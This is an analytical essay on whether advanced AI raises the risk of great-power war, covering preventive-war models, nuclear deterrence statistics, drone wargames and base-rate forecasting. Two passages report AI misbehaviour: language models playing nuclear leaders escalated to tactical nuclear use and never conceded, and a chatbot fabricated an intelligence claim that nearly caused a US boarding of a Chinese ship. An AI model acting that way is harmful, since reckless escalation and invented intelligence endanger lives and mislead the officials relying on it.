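Powell argues that preventive wars, surprise attacks and disputes over sources of power share a cause, known as a commitment problem. A large, rapid shift in power makes promises unreliable. A rising state might want to avoid war by promising a declining rival a permanent, generous share of what they are disputing. But once the rising state is stronger, it will be tempted to take that share back, and no court can enforce the promise.

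A simple condition shows when it leads to war. Let p be the declining state's chance of winning everything if it fights now, and p2 its chance if it fights after the shift. Let c be its losses from war, as a share of everything in dispute. The time after the shift accounts for a fraction d of the total value, and the time before the shift for the remaining 1 − d.

Fighting now is worth p − c. If the declining state waits, the most that the rising state can give it is everything until the shift, which is worth 1 − d. After the shift, the rising state will concede only what its rival could get by fighting then. That is p2 − c, or nothing if p2 − c is below zero. The declining state therefore fights if

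p − c > (1 − d) + d × max(0, p2 − c)

Suppose p is 0.5, c is 0.2 and d is 0.9. Fighting now is worth 0.3. Waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × (p2 − 0.2), which is less than 0.3 if p2 is below about 0.42. A fall from a 50% chance of winning to just under 42% is enough to cause war, even if the rising state would hand over everything in the meantime. The table shows the results for other values of c.

| Cost of war to the declining state (c) | It fights if its later chance of winning (p2) is below |
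|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% |
| 0.2 | 42% |
| 0.3 | 41% |
| 0.4 or more | It never fights |

Raising the cost of war makes little difference at first, because it also weakens the declining state's bargaining position later. But at a cost of 0.4, the state will not fight even if the shift would leave it helpless. At 0.5 or more, a level that nuclear retaliation could easily exceed, fighting is worth nothing.

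The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. The declining state fights if its chance of winning will fall from 50% to 30% in one step. But if the chance will fall five points at a time, with the same interval before each step, the state never has enough reason to fight, because the rising state can compensate it for each small loss. A shift is also less dangerous if it is further in the future. If the time before the shift accounted for 30% of the total value instead of 10%, no shift would be large enough to cause a war costing 0.2.

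### What the condition assumes

The condition assumes that the shift is certain, the declining state sees it coming, and the rising state will not negotiate over it, but these assumptions are often wrong.

Nobody can start a war to prevent a breakthrough that nobody foresees. So the shocks that AI-focused analysts accuse specialists of missing could cause a preventive war only if someone in power saw one coming. A complete surprise could still be dangerous for other reasons, such as the uncertainty it would create about who was stronger.

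A state may attack without being certain that the shift will come. Suppose the declining state in the example thinks there is some chance, s, that a shift will leave it with nothing, and that otherwise the balance will stay as it is. Waiting is then worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × (1 − s), which is less than 0.3 if s is above about 26%. If a state attacked at that point, the shift it feared would not have happened almost three times in four.

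Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro examine such mistakes in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They treat a shift in power as the result of a decision, such as building nuclear weapons. If rivals could see the decision clearly, the threat of attack would often deter a state from making it, and there would be no war. Rivals usually see only hints, so a state may gamble on secrecy, or its rival may attack a programme that does not exist. Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. AGI could produce the same errors, since much of the work on it is hard to observe. But RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that not knowing how large or how near the danger is could also discourage leaders from taking great risks.

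The condition also assumes that victory is final. In Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019), Silverstone says that countries that fought preventive wars usually created the greater danger they had feared by provoking hostility and a desire for revenge. Leaders who understood this would see less value in fighting now. Leaders who did not might start wars that the condition rules out.

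At best, a theory can show whether a technology makes war more likely. Even a correct one cannot predict exactly which crises will end in war. In *War Is in the Error Term*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Two rational states fight only if some uncertainty remains, and a scholar watching them cannot resolve uncertainty that the states themselves cannot. He compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin landed on heads.

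### Weapons that favour attackers

Offense-defense theory is an older attempt to connect weapons with war. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis asked whether it was easier to take territory than to defend it, and whether a state could tell its rival's offensive weapons from defensive ones. If attack is easier, a state that only wants to be safe may have to arm or strike first. If it also can't tell the weapons apart, it can't tell a frightened neighbour from an aggressive one. Jervis thought this combination was the most dangerous, and that states were safest when defense was easier and they could tell the weapons apart.

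Stephen Van Evera developed the argument in the 1990s. He held that easy conquest tempts aggressors and makes other states expand in search of safer borders. It also increases the advantage of surprise and leaves less time for diplomacy. He thought that conquest has rarely been easy in modern times, but that leaders often believe it is. In his view, European leaders made this mistake before 1914, and it helped cause the First World War. This could explain why Jan Bloch was right to predict trench warfare but wrong to expect peace, since a strong defence does not deter leaders who expect to break through it.

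Keir Lieber tested the theory against railways, artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons. He found that these technologies did not consistently affect the success of attacks in the way the theory predicts, and that leaders' beliefs about the balance had little effect on whether they went to war. He has also argued that German leaders in 1914 did not expect an easy victory. If he is right, even knowing whether AI helps attackers would do little to help experts estimate the chance of war.

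Stephen Biddle objects that the balance between attack and defence depends less on weapons than on how armies use them. An army that disperses, takes cover and keeps reserves can hold ground against weapons that would destroy a careless one. He explained the Gulf War the same way. The war in Ukraine also fits his argument fairly well, since drones stopped most armoured attacks until some units learned to clear the enemy's drone teams first.

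In 2019, Caitlin Talmadge questioned whether technology is usually what causes wars to escalate. Using evidence from the late Cold War, she argued that states often develop dangerous weapons because they have already chosen a strategy that needs them. On this view, a government that wanted to be able to disarm its rival would use AI to do so, but would have looked for other means if AI didn't exist. A specialist in that government's politics might see the danger before an AI researcher did.

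Jervis's second question may be more useful for understanding AI than his first. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. To check that a rival was not building weapons, a country would have to look deep into the rival's military and economic secrets, which the rival would be unlikely to allow. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example with distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. This might make a peaceful country look less threatening, though it would not weaken an attacker.

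### Preventive war over AGI

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether a race to AGI could lead to war. Assuming that rapid progress continues, they consider three scenarios. They think the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state would be more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

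The condition for preventive war suggests that this difference arises because a state with a monopoly has more to lose and is more likely to win. If AGI gave a state an 80% chance of winning, it would fight to prevent a fall to just under 76%, with the other numbers unchanged. It would also fight at costs of up to 0.7, compared with 0.4 for a state with an even chance. The argument is not decisive, because the United States had a nuclear monopoly after 1945 and rejected preventive war.

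RAND later published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. It still describes the probability of war as low, but it now compares preventive attacks rather than preventive wars. The change matters because an attack could be sabotage, with far smaller losses for the attacker than a war. Nuclear weapons might prevent a war over AGI without preventing attacks on data centres, although such attacks could escalate.

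Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the published study's main variables in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research (Clark 2025): the kind of power shift leaders expect, whether an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these to come quickly and last. In Clark's view, leaders who learn how powerful AI may become could be more willing to attack, a difficulty that Beall's warnings also face.

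Fear of a rival with AGI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, even if the weapons stay the same. In the condition, the cost of war is measured as a share of what is at stake, so the same destruction counts for less if leaders think they could lose everything by waiting. Suppose a war would cost 0.2 without nuclear retaliation. If retaliation would be ten times as bad as losing the dispute, a 2% chance of it raises the expected cost to about 0.4, which is enough to prevent war in the first example. If leaders think retaliation would be no worse than what their rival will do to them with AGI, the chance of retaliation must be 25% to raise the cost that much. The RAND study similarly warns that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they expected enemies to destroy them and thought they could avoid a general war.

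Others consider war over AGI much more likely. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a state racing to superintelligence runs a significant risk of great-power war unless its rivals do not understand the stakes, its rivals think they can win the race, or it can keep the project secret. They doubt that a project of that size could stay secret. A close race might then be less likely to lead to war than one with a clear leader, although both sides would have less time to make their AI safe.

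Much of this disagreement is about speed. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. There would then be no single moment when one country gained complete dominance or its rival knew it was time to attack. He also doubts that either the United States or China could hit the other's hundreds of AI sites without using nuclear weapons. His argument resembles the example in which power shifts by five points at a time. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed makes this gradual path less certain, but faster progress at a laboratory does not immediately strengthen an army.

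Governments can also influence whether a rival attacks or waits. Karl Mueller groups the options into protecting AI projects so that attacks fail, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival so that waiting looks better. Protection is expensive and has to cover many targets, since an attacker can choose the weakest. Retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, because it would accept damage to its own smaller AI industry in order to cripple its rival's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) prioritizes resilience over winning the race.

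A country that wants to reassure its rivals has to overcome the commitment problem. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise might do little, since a damaged reputation would matter little compared with lasting dominance. Even a sincere promise might not help much, because a later president could abandon it, or the same president could change once dominance was within reach. Patell and Guest therefore also consider building respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow, and using hardware to prevent AI from gaining certain abilities.

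They think partial reassurance might be enough, because a rival may doubt that AI can bring such dominance, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would use it to destroy the rival. Suppose the rival gives the first a 65% chance of being true, and each of the others a 65% chance if the one before it is true. The chance that all three are true is then about 27%, just above the 26% at which the uncertain state in the earlier example would attack. Lowering any one of the three estimates to 60% would reduce the combined chance to about 25%, and the state would wait.

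## Statistical studies and experiments on weapons and the outbreak of war

Thresholds like these come from a model, and real leaders may not behave as they do in the model. Researchers have also looked for the effects of weapons in records of past conflicts and in experiments with military officers. Statistical studies have reached different conclusions about whether nuclear weapons prevent war, largely because nuclear powers have almost never fought each other. The experiments show that the type of weapon can change how officers respond to an attack, but that response is only one step towards a war.

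### Do nuclear powers fight fewer wars?

Political scientists usually study this question by listing every pair of countries in every year and recording whether the two went to war, whether either had nuclear weapons, and other factors that might matter, such as the distance between them. They then use a regression to estimate how much each factor changes the odds of war.

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that war and lesser clashes were both more likely between two states when only one had nuclear weapons. When both had them, the odds of war dropped steeply, but the states took more risks in small disputes. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel safer starting a minor fight.

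Two doctoral students at MIT, Bell and Miller (2013), repeated the analysis with the original data and code. The published estimate implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than two states without the bomb, a figure they traced to a computational error. Using methods they considered better, they found in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars.

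The figure was so extreme because the data contained no war between two nuclear states. A standard regression estimates the rate of war that best fits the data, which for these pairs is zero, so every other pair appears infinitely more likely to go to war. The software can't reach an infinite estimate, so it stops at some enormous number that means very little.

A made-up example shows how little we can conclude from an absence of wars. Suppose ordinary pairs of states go to war once in 1,000 years on average, and 20 nuclear pairs have each gone 50 years without a war, for a total of 1,000 years. If nuclear weapons made no difference, there would still be a 37% chance of this result. Even if nuclear pairs were three times as likely to go to war as the others, the chance would be 5%. A single war would make the two rates identical, and the Correlates of War project, a standard source of data,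 counts the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil as a war.

Bell and Miller also point out that nuclear states have other reasons not to fight, such as the distance between most of them and the damage a conventional war between great powers would do. The eight nuclear powers of 2000 formed 28 pairs, only four of which shared a land border. Britain and Pakistan, for example, would probably be at peace even without nuclear weapons.

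But Bell and Miller's failure to find a significant effect doesn't show that there is none. They accept that nuclear weapons may still deter some kinds of war, such as wars of conquest. Their result therefore doesn't refute Fearon's argument that AGI would not let a state conquer a nuclear rival.

Bell and Miller also disagree with Rauchhaus about low-level conflict. They found little sign of the stability-instability paradox once they accounted for each pair of countries' earlier history of conflict. India and Pakistan, for example, were already fighting before either had the bomb. Bell and Miller did find more low-level conflict, though not more war, when only one side had the bomb. Nuclear states seemed to widen their interests and clash with countries they had not fought before.

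This finding is also fragile. Suh (2022), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, shows that it depends heavily on Bell and Miller's choices to include all pairs of states, even those with little to fight about, and to pool them in one regression. Pooling can mislead because nuclear powers differ from other countries in many ways. The United States, for example, would probably have disputes around the world even without the bomb. Using methods that better accounted for such differences, Suh found no robust evidence that the bomb makes states more aggressive, but did find that other states were less likely to target nuclear powers in military disputes.

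*Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) covers all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and reaches a compatible result. Opponents of nuclear states held back from violence, although the weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. States that were still trying to build the bomb were more prone to crises. This last finding is the most relevant to a race for AGI, but the nuclear programmes may not have caused the crises, because states may start such programmes when they already have dangerous enemies.

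These studies mostly examine whether a state has nuclear weapons, not whether its arsenal could survive an attack, which is what Aschenbrenner expects AI to change. In the model in Trager's *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2024), an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely. If the model is right, AI that threatened a rival's arsenal might make both sides more cautious about starting a war. But any war that did start could be far more dangerous.

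### Would the long peace have happened anyway?

The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the absence of war between the superpowers after 1945 the "long peace", and attributed it partly to nuclear weapons. John Mueller argued in 1988 that the weapons were essentially irrelevant. In his view, both superpowers were fairly content with the postwar world, and the memory of the Second World War was frightening enough to deter another. He compared nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and conventional war to jumping from the fifth floor. He argued that the first is more horrible to think about, but anyone even slightly satisfied with life will do neither.

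Robert Jervis replied that leaders can hope to win a conventional war quickly and with few losses, as Germany did against France in 1940, but not a war against an enemy whose nuclear weapons will survive, because no battlefield victory would protect their own cities. The memory of the First World War also failed to prevent the Second. Mueller answers that there would have been no second war in Europe without Hitler.

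No regression can settle the argument between Mueller and Jervis, because the bomb, the memory of the Second World War and the superpowers' new position all date from 1945. Their disagreement still matters for AI. If Mueller is right, governments' aims matter far more than their weapons, and AI may change the risk of war less than its enthusiasts or critics expect. If Jervis is right, nuclear weapons have already reduced that risk enormously, and AI could raise it again by making nuclear arsenals vulnerable.

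### Does an advantage for attackers lead to war?

Offense-defense theory predicts more wars when attacking is easier than defending. To test this, researchers have to measure how easy attacking is, and every available measure has a serious flaw. They can judge by the main weapons of a period, but tanks are useful for both attack and defense, and Stephen Biddle's work suggests that tactics matter more than weapons. They can count how often attackers win, but attackers tend to choose wars they expect to win.

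A third option is to measure what leaders believed. But if Van Evera is right that leaders in 1914 overestimated the advantage of attacking, the First World War is evidence against the theory when measured by weapons and evidence for it when measured by beliefs.

In 2005 Yoav Gortzak, Yoram Haftel and Kevin Sweeney reviewed attempts to measure the offense-defense balance and ran their own statistical tests, which gave the theory little support. In 2003 Karen Ruth Adams had found more attacks and conquests in periods when she judged that offense had the advantage. Judgements like hers apply to much of the world for decades at a time, so two centuries may contain only a handful of separate periods to compare, even if the data cover many countries.

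### War games with drones

An experimenter can change the weapon and keep everything else the same. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, did this by randomly assigning 28 people with military experience, half of them in air defence or drone operations, to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander on a crisis in which a fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring American ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

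All three teams that lost a crew proposed retaliatory military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. The teams that lost a drone preferred measures such as condemning Katunia at the United Nations, threatening sanctions, sending fighters to escort later flights, and moving the flights farther from the border.

The sample is only seven teams, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If three of the teams would have proposed strikes whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment would put all three in the crewed group only 1 time in 35. Lin-Greenberg also checked the result with a survey experiment on military officers.

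Some real events fit the pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. But leaders can also show restraint after losing people. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31, and the United States sent a large force to the region but did not attack.

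The games had no players on the Katunian side, so they show how officers might respond to a first attack but not whether a war would follow. They also don't measure how often states would get into such confrontations. In *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's report of a talk on his later work, Lin-Greenberg shares the worry that drones make leaders readier to use force. If drones tripled the number of confrontations and halved the chance that each would lead to war, the overall risk of war would rise by half.

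A similar experiment on AI-enabled weapons could vary whether a person or a computer had decided to fire. Some of the best-known recent experiments instead put AI in the role of national leader. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every game, and none ever chose to give in. By contrast, Reid Pauly found in the records of old American government war games that experienced human players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

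Payne's result is a good reason not to let current models make such decisions. It is weaker evidence about the chance of war, because the models had no information that real cities were at stake and governments do not seem to be planning to give them this authority. A more immediate danger is that officers will act on a model's output.

### The Chinese ship

This appears to have happened in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) write for CNN that an intelligence report circulated in the US military with the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military planned to intercept the ship. Armed Americans were preparing to board it, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at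 the report and discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's account of how the mistake spread. An analyst in Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and the chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, so it looked like any other. In August, the head of that command, Admiral Frank Bradley, had warned that hostile groups with simple AI tools were undermining trust in digital information (*AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, Defense One, 2026), but in this case the false information came from an American analyst.

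One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. A boarding might also have ended without fighting. In 1993, the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. After a standoff of several weeks, inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious, but the two countries did not fight. Boarding a ship by force during a war would have been more dangerous than that inspection.

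The danger in 2026 came from an error, not from either country's fear that the other was about to overtake it. The error did not require AGI. The incident was also not a flash war of the kind Brundage describes, because people had time to check the report and stop the operation. AI would raise the risk of war in this way only if it made such errors more common or harder to catch. It could do both, since it produces convincing reports quickly and, according to CNN, American military and intelligence organisations have no single standard for verifying them.

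The journalist Sam Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, accuses the technology world of worrying about imaginary catastrophes and neglecting this real one. (He is not the Stephen Biddle who studied the Gulf War.) This reverses the usual complaint, because he is accusing the people who think most about advanced AI of overlooking a danger. CFR had already asked foreign-policy experts about misread signals in its survey.

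### Too few great-power wars

There have been only about ten wars with great powers on both sides since 1815, depending on the definition. Researchers get larger samples by adding other countries, smaller clashes or imaginary crises, but then they have to assume that these cases are relevant to the United States and China. That assumption is especially doubtful for nuclear weapons, since much of the evidence on fighting between nuclear neighbours comes from India and Pakistan.

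Aaron Clauset analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it became statistically distinguishable from a lucky run. Counting wars therefore cannot yet rule out luck as the explanation, though it doesn't show that the peace is luck.

A count of zero also can't show how close the world came to war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that the risk was high throughout the Cold War and that governments managed it successfully, sometimes only barely, partly because they had hours to make decisions. Mueller would say the risk was low all along. Both explanations fit the record, which contains no great-power wars except Korea. But AI that left leaders with minutes instead of hours would be much more dangerous if the first explanation is correct.

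## Adding a possible break to an estimate of war risk

Governments cannot wait another century for better data, so their advisers have to start from the historical record and then judge whether AI will make it a poor guide. AI-focused analysts and security specialists can both express their views in one calculation with three inputs: the yearly chance of war if nothing changes, the probability that AI brings a structural break, and how much a break would raise or lower that yearly chance.

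### Choosing a base rate

The usual way to estimate the first input is to divide the number of past wars by the number of years, but the result depends heavily on which wars and years are counted. The first three rows of the table use this method. The last row comes from *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019), which estimates how often to expect a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

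| What counts | Years | Wars | Chance per year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wars with great powers on both sides | 1816–2026 | about 10 | 4.7% | 38% |
| The same | 1946–2026 | 1 (Korea) | 1.2% | 12% |
| The same | 1954–2026 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Wars as deadly as the Second World War | 1823–2003 | 1 | 0.6% | 6% |

War is still possible despite the zero in the third row. Laplace's rule of succession allows for this by adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a war and one without. That gives one war in 75 years, or 1.3% a year.

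Someone who relies entirely on history could therefore defend a ten-year risk from 6% to 38%. The lower figures come from counting only enormous wars or from leaving out the years before 1946. Leaving out those years makes sense only if the rate of war really fell around then.

### Whether the peace since 1945 is luck

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) tested whether the danger of war had changed after the Second World War. The sizes of wars follow a power law, in which most cases are small and a few are gigantic. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, he writes, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. A long run of small wars is therefore normal even if the underlying danger stays the same.

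He counted a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter. Before 1940 a large war began every 6.2 years on average, and from 1940 to 2003 one began every 12.8 years. To see whether luck could explain the difference, he kept the starting dates of all 95 wars and gave each war a size drawn at random from the record. Of these simulated histories, 62% contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1939.

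Clauset concludes that any change in the risk of war cannot have been dramatic. But large wars became half as frequent, and his test cannot distinguish a halving of the risk from luck. He also counts wars between any two states, and suggests that fewer wars among European powers may have coincided with more wars elsewhere. His totals could therefore hide a real fall in the risk of great-power war.

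Other researchers think the world did become more peaceful. Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, made three main changes to Clauset's analysis. They divided battle deaths by world population, included civil wars, and moved the possible break from 1945 to 1950, which put the Korean War in the earlier, more violent period. For many sizes of war, they could then reject the hypothesis that nothing had changed, but they could not reject it for the very largest wars. Only 2 of the 362 wars before 1946 in their data were as deadly as the First World War, relative to population. At that rate, there would be a 31% chance that none of the next 212 wars would be that deadly.

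Their result depends on dividing by population. This makes sense for estimating a person's chance of dying in a war, but it is less useful for judging whether governments will start one. Clauset points out that dividing by population implies a war in Yemen should become more violent if Canada's population doubles.

Some statisticians have estimated the date of the break from the data. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, found that 1950 was the most likely date for a change in the number of battle deaths per war. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found changes around 1910 and 1950, and also in the 1830s and 1994. If the process has changed several times in two centuries, a long peace is weak evidence that it won't change again.

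A long peace is still some evidence of a safer world. Suppose great-power wars used to begin at a rate of 2% a year, and the rate either never changed or fell to 0.4% after the Korean War. The chance of 73 years without a war would be 23% at the old rate and 75% at the lower one. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should now be about 77% sure that the rate fell, and should put the risk of a great-power war over the next ten years at about 7%. More than half of that risk comes from the possibility that the rate never changed.

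### One calculation for both groups

The chance that a war begins in a given year, if none has begun yet, is the hazard rate. If q is the probability of a break, and a break multiplies the hazard rate by m, then

total risk = (1 − q) × risk without a break + q × risk with a break

The value of q depends mostly on judgements about the arrival and effects of AI, while m is a judgement about the risk of war. Governments' fear of AGI could start a break before AGI exists, so q is not the same as the probability that AGI arrives.

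Suppose the hazard rate is 0.5%, the period is ten years, and any break comes after year five. These numbers, like the values of q and m below, are illustrative. Without a break, the chance of war is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.89%. If a break raises the rate fivefold, to 2.5%, for the last five years, the chance of war over the whole period is 1 − 0.995⁵ × 0.975⁵, or 14.07%. An AI-focused analyst who gives this break a 30% chance should estimate the total risk at 0.7 × 4.89% + 0.3 × 14.07%, or about 7.6%. A security specialist who gives a break a 10% chance, and expects it to raise the rate by only 50%, should estimate about 5.0%.

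| | A break multiplies the rate by 1.5 | A break multiplies the rate by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **10% chance of a break** | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| **30% chance of a break** | 5.2% | 7.6% |

If the analyst persuades the specialist only that a break is more likely, the specialist's estimate rises from 5.0% to 5.2%. If the analyst persuades them only that a break would be more dangerous, it rises to 5.8%. Most of the difference between their estimates remains unless both beliefs change, because the added risk is roughly proportional to q × (m − 1). In this example, arguing about when AGI will arrive would achieve little unless the two also discussed why it might lead to war.

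The base rate can matter more than either belief. If the specialist used the 1.2% rate for 1946–2026 and kept the same doubts about AI, their estimate would be about 12%, well above the analyst's 7.6%. The size of someone's war-risk estimate therefore doesn't prove whether they have underrated or understood technology.

A break could also make war less likely, for example if AI helped countries verify agreements. If m were 0.5, a 30% chance of a break would lower the total to 4.5%. A possible break can still change the estimate when its direction is uncertain. If a break were equally likely to multiply the rate by five or divide it by five, the average multiplier would be 2.6, and the total would rise to about 6.0%.

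### Which past cases to use

A driver on a mountain road may be young, sober and in an old car. Young drivers, sober drivers and drivers of old cars have different accident rates, and no rule determines which rate applies to this driver. This is called the reference class problem. It also arises when estimating the risk of war between the United States and China. They are two nuclear powers, a leading state and a rising one, and rivals in an arms race, and each description points to a different set of past cases.

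OpenAI's paper on international security suggests that the early Cold War may be the closest parallel to AI. The comparison is reasonable, but a single case can only suggest how a crisis might develop, not how often such crises end in war.

Some writers doubt that numbers are appropriate. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, discusses estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. He distinguishes risk, where past cases provide a distribution, from uncertainty, where there are no cases to build one from. He accepts percentages as statements of subjective confidence, but not as odds like those of a lottery. The economics writer Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, writes that even an accurate forecast can be a forecast of the wrong thing. He describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing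 power, but gave little thought to whether people would get it from mainframes or laptops.

These are good reasons not to take the second digit of 7.6% seriously. But leaving AI out of the calculation is also a guess, because it gives the same result as setting q to zero or m to one. History contains neither wars nor years of peace between countries with AGI, so it cannot justify a q of zero. Similarly, the fact that no country had built an atomic bomb by 1938 was not evidence that none would.

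### Choosing the multiplier

The opposite mistake is to invent a multiplier. *Composite model* (2026), an online forecast, starts from a rate of about 1% a year for the largest great-power wars and multiplies it by three to six because of debt, political polarisation, militarisation, US-China rivalry and other current conditions. It concludes that the risk of a major great-power war over 25 years is about 50%. Most of that result comes from the multiplier, since the risk would be only 22% at 1% a year, and a constant multiplier of three would raise it to 53%.

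Such a multiplier may also count the same danger twice. Many past great powers were in debt, arming and hostile to each other when they went to war, so the base rate already reflects these conditions. A base rate that starts in 1816 also covers the arrival of railways, machine guns, aircraft and nuclear weapons. The multiplier for AI should therefore include only the risk that AI adds beyond the usual effects of new weapons.

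Large wars became about half as frequent after 1939 in Clauset's data. If nuclear weapons caused the whole change, their m was about 0.5. This is only a rough comparison, because the drop could be due to chance and much else changed at the same time.

Another way is to ask people for both the probability of an event and its effect on the risk. *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk* summarizes a study, published by Open Nuclear Network (2024), that asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters to do this for nuclear catastrophe by 2045. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 a 25% chance and thought it would roughly double the risk. The median participant thought a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but the median expert gave this conflict only a 5% chance.

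The calculation depends on whether people expect an event to double the overall estimate or the risk without the event. If an invasion has a 25% chance and would double the overall estimate, then futures with an invasion account for half of the total risk (0.25 × 2). The risk with an invasion is then three times the risk without one, so m is 3, not 2. The conflict between Russia and NATO has a 5% chance and would triple the overall estimate, so it accounts for only 15% of the total risk (0.05 × 3), although it would be more dangerous than an invasion if it happened.

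These are still opinions, but other people can examine and challenge them one at a time. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops in which subject experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chance of escalation in the same hypothetical scenarios. In a similar exercise, AI-focused analysts and security specialists could estimate how likely war is with AGI and without it, the question missing from the surveys.

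Smaller events might also provide some evidence. Harford reports that Philip Tetlock is involved in a project in which AI systems forecast disasters of different sizes, partly because smaller losses are easier to observe and may provide evidence about larger ones. Dangerous encounters between American and Chinese forces are more common than wars, so a break might appear there first. But, as with drones, more encounters would not necessarily mean a higher risk of war.

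### Forecasts conditional on AGI

The nearest thing to a published estimate is the forecast for a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* An early group of 36 forecasters gave a median of 10% and an average of 13.5%, so a few must have given much higher probabilities than the rest. By autumn 2025, the combined estimate of 60 forecasters was 8%. On a companion question, will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (2024), 34 forecasters gave a 30% chance that deterrence would no longer hold. The answers suggest that many forecasters can imagine deterrence failing without a world war.

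The samples are small, and a world war is a narrower category than a great-power war. Larger surveys have covered other dangers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, but such an event need not involve war.

Even if the Metaculus estimate is right, it does not show whether AGI would make war more likely. A risk of 8% over five years is about 1.7% a year, which is more than three times a base rate of 0.5% but slightly below a base rate of 2%.
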